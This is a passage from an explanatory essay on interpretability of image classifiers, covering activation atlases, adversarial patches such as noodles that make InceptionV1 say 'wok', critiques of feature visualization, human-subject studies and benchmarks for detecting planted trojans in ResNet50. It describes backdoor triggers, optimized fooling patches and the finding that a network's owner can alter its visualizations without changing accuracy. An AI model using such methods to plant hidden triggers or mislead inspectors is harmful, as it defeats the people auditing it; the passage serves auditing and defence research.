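Balancing the data does not fix the baseball error, because baseballs are presumably about equally rare in photographs of sharks and whales. Training on whale photographs with baseballs pasted in might teach the network to ignore baseballs near whales, but the same detector could still respond to other red and white objects that nobody thought to paste in.

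Separate detectors would be a more thorough solution. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into features with more specific meanings. *PURE* (2024) groups a neuron's activations by the circuits that produced them and treats each group as a separate neuron. This worked well for neurons with clearly distinct meanings, but two groups were not enough for one neuron that seemed to have three meanings.

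Both methods could help with a neuron that responds to cats and cars, but it is less clear that they would help with the shark. If stitching and teeth activate the same detectors in earlier layers, the circuits behind them are also the same, and a method like PURE has nothing to separate. The network would have to learn to distinguish stitching from teeth, which would require training examples in which the difference matters.

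### Ten patches and a thousand photographs

A single photograph of a whale with a baseball in the corner is weak evidence, because anyone who tries enough photographs will find one that works. Carter and colleagues therefore tested sets of ten patches, including the ones above, on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the class in question. The classifier switched to the intended class on about 2 in 5 photographs. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they could choose the most effective patch size and the best of the four corners.

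That second figure is informative because it is so low. If the four corners were like independent attempts, each with a 40 per cent chance, then at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent, of photographs. The actual rate of about 50 per cent suggests that the outcome depends much more on the photograph and the patch than on the corner. Presumably some photographs are so typical of their class that no small patch can change the answer. (This assumes that the first figure comes from one position per photograph, at a reasonable size.)

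A patch can also change the label by covering evidence for the original one. If the only sign that a photograph shows a grey whale is in the top left corner, anything pasted there might produce "great white shark". To check for this, Carter and colleagues compared each patch with a patch of random noise. To the extent that a baseball works better than noise, its content must matter.

But noise does not look like an object, so comparing against it doesn't rule out that any round white object would have worked as well as a baseball. A golf ball would be a better control for the claim about stitching. For the noodles, one could paste in rice, which is also food but has no strands. The classifier also labels some frying pans "wok" without any patch, so the fairest measure is the rate of that label with the patch minus the rate without it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell define success this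 way in their own patch tests, where they also automatically found working patches for the three 2019 cases.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, provide a useful comparison for the success rate of 2 in 5, although they used a different network, ResNet50. They pasted small copies of real photographs of a randomly chosen class onto other photographs. The network's average confidence in the pasted class was only 0.0024. Even a picture of the right object usually fails to change the classification if it is small and the rest of the photograph shows something unrelated. The noodles and baseballs did very well by comparison, but they had the advantage of working between classes that were already easy to confuse.

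Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every pair of classes yields such patches, and that some of the odd pictures in the plots have no effect when someone pastes a photo of the real object into an image. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the article presents three of them, all in one network. The success rates apply to patches that the researchers had picked out as promising and don't measure how common such faults are. The researchers expected that a different approach would work better for finding patches systematically. They claim that the atlas revealed these patches before anyone knew to look for them, and Carter told VentureBeat much the same about the noodles.

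### From pasted noodles to noodles in a pan

The patch test shows that adding noodles to a photograph can cause InceptionV1 to classify it as a wok. This is stronger evidence than an attribution, which only estimates such an effect. But the test places the noodles in a corner, inside a sharp-edged rectangle with its own scale and lighting. In a kitchen, the noodles would be in the pan and hide part of its shape. A convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere, so the corner position is less of a concern than the sharp edges and the unobstructed pan, which could change the result in either direction.

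Real photographs avoid this problem. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests a suspected feature by collecting photographs that show it without the object, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds, and checking whether classifiers still give the object's label. To test noodles this way, one would collect photographs of frying pans with and without noodles and compare how often a classifier labels them "wok".

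The explanation for the fault also needs its own test. Carter and colleagues did not report how many wok photographs contain noodles, and there seems to be no published count. ImageNet's own labels can't provide one, because they name only one object per photograph. The re-annotation of ImageNet described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) allows several labels per photograph, but it might not provide a count either, because its labels come from the same 1,000 classes, which include carbonara but not noodles in general.

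Someone could check this by counting the training photographs that contain noodles in each class. Each class has at most 1,300 photographs, so checking all of them at ten seconds each would take a little over seven hours. If the two classes had noodles equally often, the effect of noodles on the network would need another explanation. Perhaps the strands resemble some other feature of wok photographs, in which case the noodle detector would be a multi-use feature too. Until someone does the count, the most famous misleading correlation found with an activation atlas remains a plausible guess about the data, backed by a good test of the network's behaviour.

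### Patches made by optimization

Someone who only wants to fool a classifier has better tools than noodles. Brown and colleagues make a patch by gradient ascent, much as feature visualization makes a picture. They look for the patch p with the highest average value of

log P(target class | photograph x with p pasted in at location l, after transformation t)

The average covers many photographs, locations, rotations and sizes, so the patch works almost anywhere. In one demonstration, the network VGG16 identified a banana on a table with 97 per cent confidence. With a printed sticker next to the banana, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. Brown and colleagues used an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, and it was much less effective than the optimized patches.

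Carter and colleagues accept that optimized patches are far more effective than theirs, but optimized patches are hard to learn from. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues show one that makes a network mistake bees for flies. It consists of high-frequency patterns without any coherent objects, and a person who studies it learns little except that the network can make this mistake. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell caution that even when an optimized patch contains something recognizable, the network may be responding to a hidden pattern in the patch and not to what a person sees there.

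An ordinary photograph of noodles is much less likely to hide such a pattern, because nobody optimized it against the network. Anyone who has seen the noodle patch work can also predict that the classifier will have trouble with frying pans full of noodles, and can test that prediction. The toaster sticker suggests no comparable prediction about ordinary photographs.

In *Shark or Baseball?*, MacSurfer's repost of a 2019 WIRED article, Olah agreed that saboteurs would have easier methods, but said he was excited that people can learn enough about a network's inner workings to trick it. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, considered the atlas a useful step but of somewhat limited use for now, because networks were growing faster than the means of interpreting them. Olah worried that "maybe you're fooling yourself" by reading familiar concepts into the pictures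 or settling for easy explanations. A patch test protects well against this, but it covers only one of an atlas's thousands of pictures at a time.

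## Whether generated images show how the network handles photographs

Inspectors will never run a patch test on most pictures in an atlas, so they largely have to assume that a generated picture activates the same detectors as the photographs it represents. If the picture produces the same final response through different detectors, it may show something the network doesn't use when it classifies a photograph of a real pan of noodles.

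In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this assumption on InceptionV1 and found that it fails in most of the network. They also showed that someone who controls a network can change its visualizations with almost no effect on its accuracy.

### The similarity check

The test uses pictures that the 2017 method generates for whole classes. With a neuron in the middle of the network, people have to guess what it detects. A class's logit is easier, because everyone knows which photographs ought to raise it. For each layer, the check goes like this:

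1. Record the layer's activations for photographs of a class, such as cats, and for pictures generated for that class.
2. Measure how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class. Cats share paws and fur, so they should activate many of the same neurons.
3. Measure the same thing for photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane.
4. Measure it for a generated cat and a photograph of a cat.
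5. Put the result on a scale where 1 is the similarity from step 2 and 0 is the similarity from step 3.

score = (generated − different class) / (same class − different class)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarity is 0.40 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.22 for the generated picture. The score is then 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1. A score of 0 means that the generated cat resembles photographs of cats no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does, though there can still be some similarity.

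The measure of similarity is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the activations. If four neurons have activations of 9, 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph and 50, 8, 2 and 1 for a generated picture, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. The check therefore doesn't penalize a generated picture for activating the network more strongly than a photograph. Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

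The generated pictures' scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Odd edges and textures in the early layers would matter little, but the low scores extend to layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce cat-like activations. The rise near the end offers limited reassurance, because the search explicitly raises the class's logit, and the last layers can hardly produce a high "cat" logit without some cat-like activations. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that similarity in a late layer doesn't prove that the activations arose in the same way.

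A reviewer asked whether the pictures might score badly just because they look unlike anything in ImageNet. The researchers therefore recalculated the two ends of the scale with less familiar photographs. They used ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same 1,000 classes, and NINCO, which has only objects from outside those classes. Same-class photographs from either set were still much more similar to each other than the generated pictures were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the low scores, although a generated picture may be far stranger than anything in NINCO.

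The check was small. Comparing everything with everything would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten random classes, ten generated pictures for each, and a sample of the possible comparisons. The scores are also unstable in layers where the two ends of the scale are close together. If the ends are 0.02 apart, a change of 0.01 in a generated picture's similarity moves its score by half the scale. The researchers left out the few layers with a gap of less than 0.01. Because the comparison includes every position in a layer, a picture with cat faces scattered all over it may score lower because of its arrangement as well as its content. I would be surprised if these problems accounted for the whole result, but they make the exact scores less certain.

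The check can also pass a picture that includes things the neuron doesn't respond to, which is a serious weakness when looking for misleading correlations. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a neuron responds to the grass alone. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a realistic generated picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the neuron doesn't respond to the cow. A picture of bare grass would represent the neuron more accurately but might well score lower, because photographs of cows also activate detectors for legs and horns. A low score is therefore a reason for doubt, but a high score doesn't show that a picture isolates the cause of a response from the things that usually appear with it.

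### Why the highest point is not enough

Feature visualization looks for the input at which a function, such as a neuron's activation, is largest, and sometimes for the input at which it is smallest. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that even a perfect visualization, which finds exactly where the function is largest, would reveal almost nothing about its other values.

Take two invented neurons that respond to the amount of noodles in a picture, from 0 (none) to 1 (a full plate):

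| Amount of noodles | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both have a minimum of 0 without noodles and a maximum of 1 with a full plate, so the same two pictures can represent both. For half a plate, neuron A gives 0 and neuron B gives 1. Anyone who has only the two pictures must make the same prediction for both neurons, and will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A person who had seen no pictures, and knew only that activations range from 0 to 1, could do as well by always guessing 0.5. (The flat stretches create ties for the maximum and minimum, but tilting them slightly would remove the ties and hardly change the example.)

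The main theorem generalizes this. Take any function in one of several broad classes, and any rule for turning its highest and lowest points into predictions. Some function in the same class then has the same highest and lowest points, with the same values there, and for that function

largest error of the prediction ≥ (maximum − minimum) / 2

Guessing the midpoint never gives a larger error than that, so the visualization isn't guaranteed to improve on guessing. A second theorem covers the easier task of predicting only whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table lists the results for different kinds of prior knowledge.

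| What one already knows about the function | Can one reliably predict its other values? | Can one tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits its training distribution as well as possible | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
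| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The row for weighted sums is the most surprising, and it bears on misleading features. Suppose one neuron's activation is the amount of noodles, and another's is 1 minus the visibility of the pan's long handle. Both neurons reach their maximum on noodles without a handle and their minimum on a handle without noodles, but on a photograph with both, the first is at 1 and the second at 0. A generated picture of noodles without a handle therefore can't show whether a neuron responds to the noodles or to the missing handle.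 Geirhos and colleagues note that a search with an added penalty might do better for weighted sums, and practical methods do use penalties, but a deep network is not a weighted sum of its pixels.

These are worst-case results. The theorem guarantees a large error for some input and some function, but the input need not resemble a photograph, and training might never produce the function. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge the second point and leave it as an open problem, although they argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. Their theory allows that pictures may help with many actual neurons, but it implies that nobody can tell from the picture alone which neurons those are.

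They also tested the theory's prediction that simpler neurons should be easier to interpret. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during optimization. Units with straighter first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (turning and interpretability had a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole search deviated from a straight line, was unrelated to interpretability, so the evidence is preliminary.

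### From class pictures to atlas pictures

Unlike the pictures in this test, an atlas picture is optimized toward an average of the network's responses to real photographs. No published test seems to have applied the similarity check to atlas pictures, so how far the critique applies to them has to be inferred.

The theory applies less strongly to atlases because they use real responses. An inspector who has only a generated picture for a single neuron must infer from it which photographs activate the neuron. In an atlas, each vector in a cell came from a known photograph, and so did its attributions. A bad picture doesn't change the vectors or attributions, but it misleads the inspector. If a cell full of noodle vectors has a picture that looks like hair, its attribution to "wok" is still high, but the inspector will look for the wrong cause.

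A generated image can also produce the target activations through unusual responses in earlier layers. A feature inversion at mixed4c has to produce roughly the right activation vector there, which is a much stricter requirement than a high value for one logit, but the earlier layers need not respond as they do to photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) notes that inverting a late layer introduces differences that the layer ignores, while inverting an early one gives an image closer to the original. This suggests that an atlas of mixed5b should be more vulnerable to this problem than an atlas of mixed3b, because more layers precede mixed5b and could respond unusually.

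The averaging in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* is another problem, because a cell's average may match no real image, as with the furry noodles. The network then has no usual way of computing that average from a photograph, so the cell's picture can't show one.

Researchers could test this by adapting the check. For each cell, they would crop the parts of the photographs that its vectors came from and compare the crops' activations in every earlier layer with those of the cell's picture. Crops from the same cell would define 1 on the scale, and crops from other cells would define 0. If crops from the same cell were hardly more similar to each other than to crops from other cells, that would suggest that the cell mixes unrelated things.

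### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues consider these pictures useful for analysing what happens inside a network, but recommend them only for exploratory use, not confirmatory use. An exploratory use would be noticing noodles on the "wok" side of a plot, then pasting noodles into photographs of frying pans to see how the classifier responds. Their results undermine confirmatory use, such as retraining the classifier and declaring the problem solved because the new atlas shows no noodles.

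The patch test fits this division well because it uses only photographs. If a generated picture misleads an inspector, the result is one failed test. An omission is harder to catch, because an inspector who doesn't see the noodles in a cell's picture won't think to test them.

Geirhos and colleagues repeat a recommendation from Olah's group to combine generated images with examples from the dataset. Gorton uses both, and the dataset examples show how a feature behaves on ordinary images.

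The choice of photographs matters. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their theory also covers the photographs with the highest activations, since two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that searching a dataset for the highest activations tends to return a few extreme examples. Gorton instead divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each. This would quickly distinguish the two invented noodle neurons, because photographs with half a plate of noodles would appear in the top interval for one and the bottom interval for the other.

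There is also some evidence, from a case where the answer was already known, that generated pictures can give correct hints. Bladon and Bent used the same settings to generate pictures for seven brain regions in a model that predicts brain activity. The region for motion gave streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the pictures were still images. From the first visual area to the fourth, the patterns became larger and more organized, as neuroscientists would expect. But the region for places gave only parallel lines, and the picture for the third visual area activated the fourth area (0.251) more strongly than the third (0.179). Someone who didn't know the neuroscience would have got some good hints and some poor ones. The model was not a classifier, and the comparison concerned what the pictures looked like, not how the network processed them.

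### Newer methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the similarity check. *Feature Accentuation* did so in 2024, with a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. It changes the photograph to raise a chosen activation, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original photograph's activations in an earlier layer:

score = activation of the feature − λ × distance from the original activations

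With a moderate λ, the altered photographs of a class were on average more similar to the class's other photographs than those photographs were to each other. Conventional feature visualizations again did poorly.

This result passes the test, but the test is easier than it looks because an unaltered photograph would already score about 1 and the penalty directly rewards similar activations. The result shows that one can exaggerate a feature without making the network process the image in an unusual way, but not that the feature was in the photograph to begin with. When the researchers raised the logit for "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a school bus appeared, although the network had detected no sign of one in the original. They therefore use attribution to hide changes in places that didn't contribute to the response. *Feature Accentuation* also warns that the penalty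 could make spurious features harder to reveal.

An atlas could use this idea by starting each picture from the photograph whose activation vector is closest to the cell's average. But parts of the photograph's background might remain, such as a wok in a picture that is supposed to show only noodles.

There seem to be no published results of the check for the methods of 2025 and 2026. The closest is a test by Görgün and colleagues of whether ResNet50 assigned the pictures generated from it to the intended class. It did so for 21 per cent of the pictures from the 2017 method, 29 per cent of those from MACO and 99.9 per cent of those from VITAL. It classified one MACO picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. The low figures are striking because the older methods try to raise the logit for the intended class. But a high figure proves little about whether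 the network processes the pictures as it does photographs. DeepInversion, which like VITAL uses activation statistics, reached 100 per cent, but CLIP recognized only 30 per cent of its pictures.

Görgün and colleagues also compared generated pictures for 90 neurons inside ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Their measure can be read as the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a photograph picked at random from those 50. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the 2017 method and 0.26 for MACO. So, at least with these settings, the older methods often produced weaker activations than real photographs do. The impossibility theorems assume that the search finds the true maximum, but in practice it may not.

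VITAL would probably do better on the similarity check than the 2017 method, because it matches the activations of photographs in several layers. But the check is also less informative about VITAL, because VITAL already optimizes for much of what the check measures.

Zhou and colleagues evaluated EnergyDPS using human and AI raters and two automatic scores for image quality. On 100 features, one of these scores averaged 0.58 for EnergyDPS and 0.42 for MACO, at similar levels of activation. The evaluation did not compare activations in the layers before the feature. Because the diffusion model keeps the pictures close to natural images, the earlier layers may well respond to them much as they do to photographs. But the diffusion model could also add a cow when the feature responds only to grass, and the similarity check would not detect this.

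## Experiments on whether visualizations help find faults

An inspector could misread a generated picture even if it passes the similarity check. Since 2020, researchers have tested how well people read such pictures, at first by asking them to predict what activates a neuron. In other experiments, researchers plant a fault in a network and count how often a visualization exposes it, which is closer to what an inspector wants from an atlas.

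### Predicting which photograph activates a neuron

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that activate a neuron of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activate it least. They then asked which of two new photographs also activates the neuron strongly. In some trials the reference images came from the 2017 feature visualization method, and in others they were ImageNet photographs.

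With generated reference images, the ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs, they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, felt more certain, and gave their correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

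These percentages overstate how often people know the answer, because guessing alone gets about half the answers right. If people know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. People with 82 per cent accuracy would then know the answer in 64 per cent of trials, and people with 92 per cent accuracy would know it in 84 per cent.

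An atlas shows one picture per cell and no examples of weak activation. A second experiment, with 23 people, included a condition like this. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| References for each neuron | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64 | 73 |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72 | 91 |

By the same calculation, people with a single generated picture knew the answer in only 28 per cent of trials. (The second row repeats the first experiment. Generated images scored 72 per cent this time and 82 before, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.)

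This experiment is only loosely comparable to using an atlas. The picture in an atlas cell represents a whole activation vector, which may be less ambiguous than a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The viewer can also use the neighbouring cells and the class label. But Borowski and colleagues made their task as easy as they could by choosing test photographs from the extremes of each neuron's activation range.

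People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and neurons hand-picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than neurons chosen at random.

### Harder photographs and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same task to more than 1,900 people, using 767 neurons from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither larger networks nor more training images made neurons easier to interpret. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on every network, and no newer network beat InceptionV1. Generated images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers compared the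 two.

They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking test photographs from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the most extreme ones in ImageNet. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated images.

This result suggests that generated pictures may not help people predict how a classifier handles ordinary photographs. An atlas may have the same problem, even though each of its pictures depicts an average of ordinary activation vectors, because the search for the picture reproduces only the direction of that average and can exaggerate its strength. A viewer may therefore still have to reason from an extreme picture to moderate examples, which people in this experiment could hardly do.

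Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in the task itself (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, May 2026). They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it, and kept the weakly activating ones. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. People can evidently solve some trials by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer.

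The flaw is large enough to change conclusions. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, but ResNet50 was 23 points above its own baseline and the transformer about 26 points above its own, so their order reverses. Part of the 82 per cent for generated images may also come from the weakly activating references, which an atlas doesn't have. The flaw doesn't affect the 64 per cent figure for single pictures.

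Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others that can't be solved by elimination. People either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. For each feature, people saw a MACO picture, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responds. Excluding careless participants left about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

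In the clicking task, a click on a spot with average activation scores 50 and a click on the best possible spot scores 100. Features of a transformer with ordinary supervised training scored 86, and features of four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. The general-purpose model DINOv2 scored lowest, yet people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than in their descriptions of any other model's features. Someone reading an atlas could likewise feel sure of a wrong interpretation and would need a patch test to correct it.

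In a comparison across only six models, features that respond in one small area were easier to read than diffuse ones (the correlation was 0.91). A noodle detector would probably be easier to read than a detector for the general look of a kitchen. We can't tell from the experiment how much the generated pictures contributed, because everyone saw them together with the photographs and heatmaps.

### Predicting the effect of covering something

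Generated pictures are supposed to distinguish what causes a model's response, such as noodles, from what merely appears with it, such as the wok around them.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, put this to the test with 323 people recruited online. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels over part of it. In one copy the square sat where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. People had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron more. Different groups saw different references:

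| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated images | about 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important part | 66–67% |

Generated images helped, but no more than the alternatives. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible gives a score of 63 per cent, without any reference images. Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the volunteers.

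This is evidence against the idea that generated pictures make causes much clearer to people, but the test is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a neuron responds to noodles, and the photograph shows a wok full of noodles on a table. One copy has a square over the noodles and the other has a square over the table. Someone who wrongly believes that the neuron detects woks will also choose the copy with the uncovered wok, and will be right. To distinguish a wok detector from a noodle detector, one copy would have to cover the noodles and the other the rim of the wok. Generated pictures might have an advantage on trials like that, but an average over all trials would hide it.

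Fel and colleagues used the same task to test MACO pictures. One group saw pictures from the 2017 method, one saw MACO pictures with a mask, one saw MACO pictures without a mask, and one saw nothing. No group saw photographs from the dataset, so the improvement over the 2017 method doesn't show that MACO pictures are better than those photographs.

### Comparing altered networks with normal ones

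Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested without human participants whether a fault changes the pictures at all. They compared 24 altered ResNet50 networks with 12 normal ones that differed only in the random numbers used during training. One of the five methods they tested was the caricature, which applies feature inversion to a layer's response to a single photograph. Caricatures and atlas pictures turn activations into images in much the same way, but a caricature uses all positions of the layer at once, while an atlas picture uses an average of single-position vectors from many photographs.

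For each photograph, the researchers made a picture from the altered network and one from each normal network, and calculated

anomaly score = (average distance from the altered network's picture to the normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones)

The distance is LPIPS, which uses another neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. If the normal networks' pictures are 0.40 apart on average and the altered network's picture is 0.50 from them, the score is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. A method detects an altered network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than every normal network's.

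The table compares caricatures with integrated gradients. This attribution method averages the slope along a path, much like the remedy for saturation described earlier.

| Alteration | Networks | Detected by caricatures | Detected by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that changes behaviour on all images, such as added noise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Backdoor (a pixel pattern that triggers a wrong label) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
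| Misleading cue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The misleading cue was the number of the correct class, printed in the bottom right corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the training images. Caricatures did not reveal the problem in three of these four networks, perhaps because the 50 test photographs had no numbers on them for a caricature to show.

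A further test therefore used 40 photographs with the cue and 40 without, and measured how often a random photograph with the cue had a higher anomaly score than a random one without it. Chance would give 50 per cent, and with so few photographs anything between 40 and 60 could easily be luck. Caricatures were tested on seven layers in each of the four networks, and 25 of the 28 results fell in that range. The other three were 39, 64 and 77 per cent, all from the network trained on images that all had numbers on them. Integrated gradients reached 77 to 85 per cent on the other three networks, so a different method could detect the cue's effect on them.

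The experiment scored the caricatures with LPIPS, a distance measure that may have missed something a person would see. A small digit in the corner of a caricature would change LPIPS very little, but an inspector might notice it immediately. The caricatures may also have contained nothing of the kind. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, so it would have been useful to show the pictures to people as well.

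Denain and Steinhardt consider their tests easy, so they put more weight on the failures than on the successes. For instance, half of the backdoors involved altering 30 to 50 per cent of the training data. The tests also rely on a dozen normal networks for comparison, which someone inspecting a new classifier is unlikely to have. Atlases would be even harder to compare, since the cells in one atlas don't correspond to the cells in another.

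### People looking for planted faults

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people to find out what a classifier relied on. The classifier distinguished two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animal's colour also indicated the class when the legs were ambiguous, and the shape of the blocks was correlated with the position of the legs. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to check that the classifier had learned these correlations. Changing the colour flipped 7.1 per cent of the predictions, and changing the shape flipped 3.9 per cent. Changing the background, which was unrelated to the class, flipped 2.6 per cent, but in no consistent direction.

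Each participant saw one type of explanation and rated each attribute as relevant or irrelevant. One type, which had something in common with an atlas, used matrix factorization to split a middle layer's activations into ten patterns. It showed example images for the five patterns that correlated best with the logit. People who saw these images did worse than people who saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by logit. People who saw a third type, which showed how an image would have to change to raise or lower the logit, did about as well as those who saw the grid.

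The result is weak direct evidence about atlases. The patterns' correlations with the logit were only 0.21 to 0.34, so they may have been poor explanations, and there were no generated pictures. But the sorted grid is a strong alternative to an atlas. In the noodle case, an inspector could sort ImageNet's photographs of frying pans by how far the "wok" logit exceeds the "frying pan" logit and look at the top of the list. If those photographs were full of noodles, the inspector could get the same idea as from an atlas with far less work. However, Sixt and colleagues found in a pilot with 50 people that the grid alone didn't make both biases easy to find, so a better method would still be useful.

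Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, worked with real ImageNet photographs. They planted twelve faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet50. Each made the network give a particular label when it saw a trigger, and the researchers drew the labels at random:

| Type of trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
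| Style of the whole image | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Object that is really in the photograph | A fork makes the network answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The object triggers are the most similar to noodles. The researchers only changed the labels of training images that already contained a fork, without pasting anything into the images.

A thousand people then tried to identify the triggers, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each fault, people chose from eight possible triggers, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49 per cent of the time, about what they would score if they knew the answer 42 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise. There was no convincing sign that the 2017 feature visualizations helped,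 and no method helped people find the style triggers. The best methods came from research on fooling classifiers and searched directly for patches that change the label, although one form of class visualization also did comparatively well.

Pictures of inner neurons were less useful than pictures of the class output. To choose the neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten that raised the target class's logit most. They suspect visualizing inner neurons failed partly because a network usually detects a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and partly because many of the ten pictures had nothing to do with the trigger.

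An atlas should suffer less from the first problem, because it inverts whole activation vectors. The second problem is worse for an atlas, which has thousands of pictures instead of ten. A class activation atlas would have far fewer pictures, but it could show the trigger only if the sample included the trigger's vectors. In the altered training set, one image in 3,000 had the smiley, which covered about 8 per cent of the image. An atlas made from a million of these photographs, with one vector from each, would include about 27 vectors from the smiley. That is about a quarter of the vectors in an average cell of a 100-by-100 grid, if the projection kept them together. An atlas made from clean photographs would include none. For this reason, Casper and colleagues favour methods that need no dataset.

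### What later entries found

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a public competition that continued this benchmark. One entry beat the record of 49 per cent by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. The entries still failed to reveal style triggers.

The network also contained four secret faults, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants had to name these objects without a list of options. Two of the five entries identified all four, and both compared the altered network with a normal one. One of them, TextCAVs, used words instead of generated pictures. It measured how sensitive each class was to each word in a long list and picked out the words that mattered more to the altered network than to the normal one.

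A third entry, Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization, found three of the four. Its developers noticed that maximizing a class's logit tended to show the class's strongest ordinary features and hide the planted one. The same would presumably happen with woks, since an image made by maximizing the wok logit would mostly show pans. An atlas has an advantage here because noodles can have their own cell even if they affect the logit less than the pan does.

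The benchmark only gives credit for finding the faults its designers planted, so it can count a real misleading correlation as a wrong answer. For the class "punching bag", SNAFUE, a method that searches for natural patches, led to the guess "boxing gloves", but the planted trigger was a potted plant. The network may well have learned to associate boxing gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs.

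The designers also warn that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Networks tend to learn a very strong link between a trigger and its label, while noodles are one weak clue among many.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

In the main benchmark, people were given pictures made for the right class and eight options that included the answer. Someone with a new classifier has neither of these aids. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

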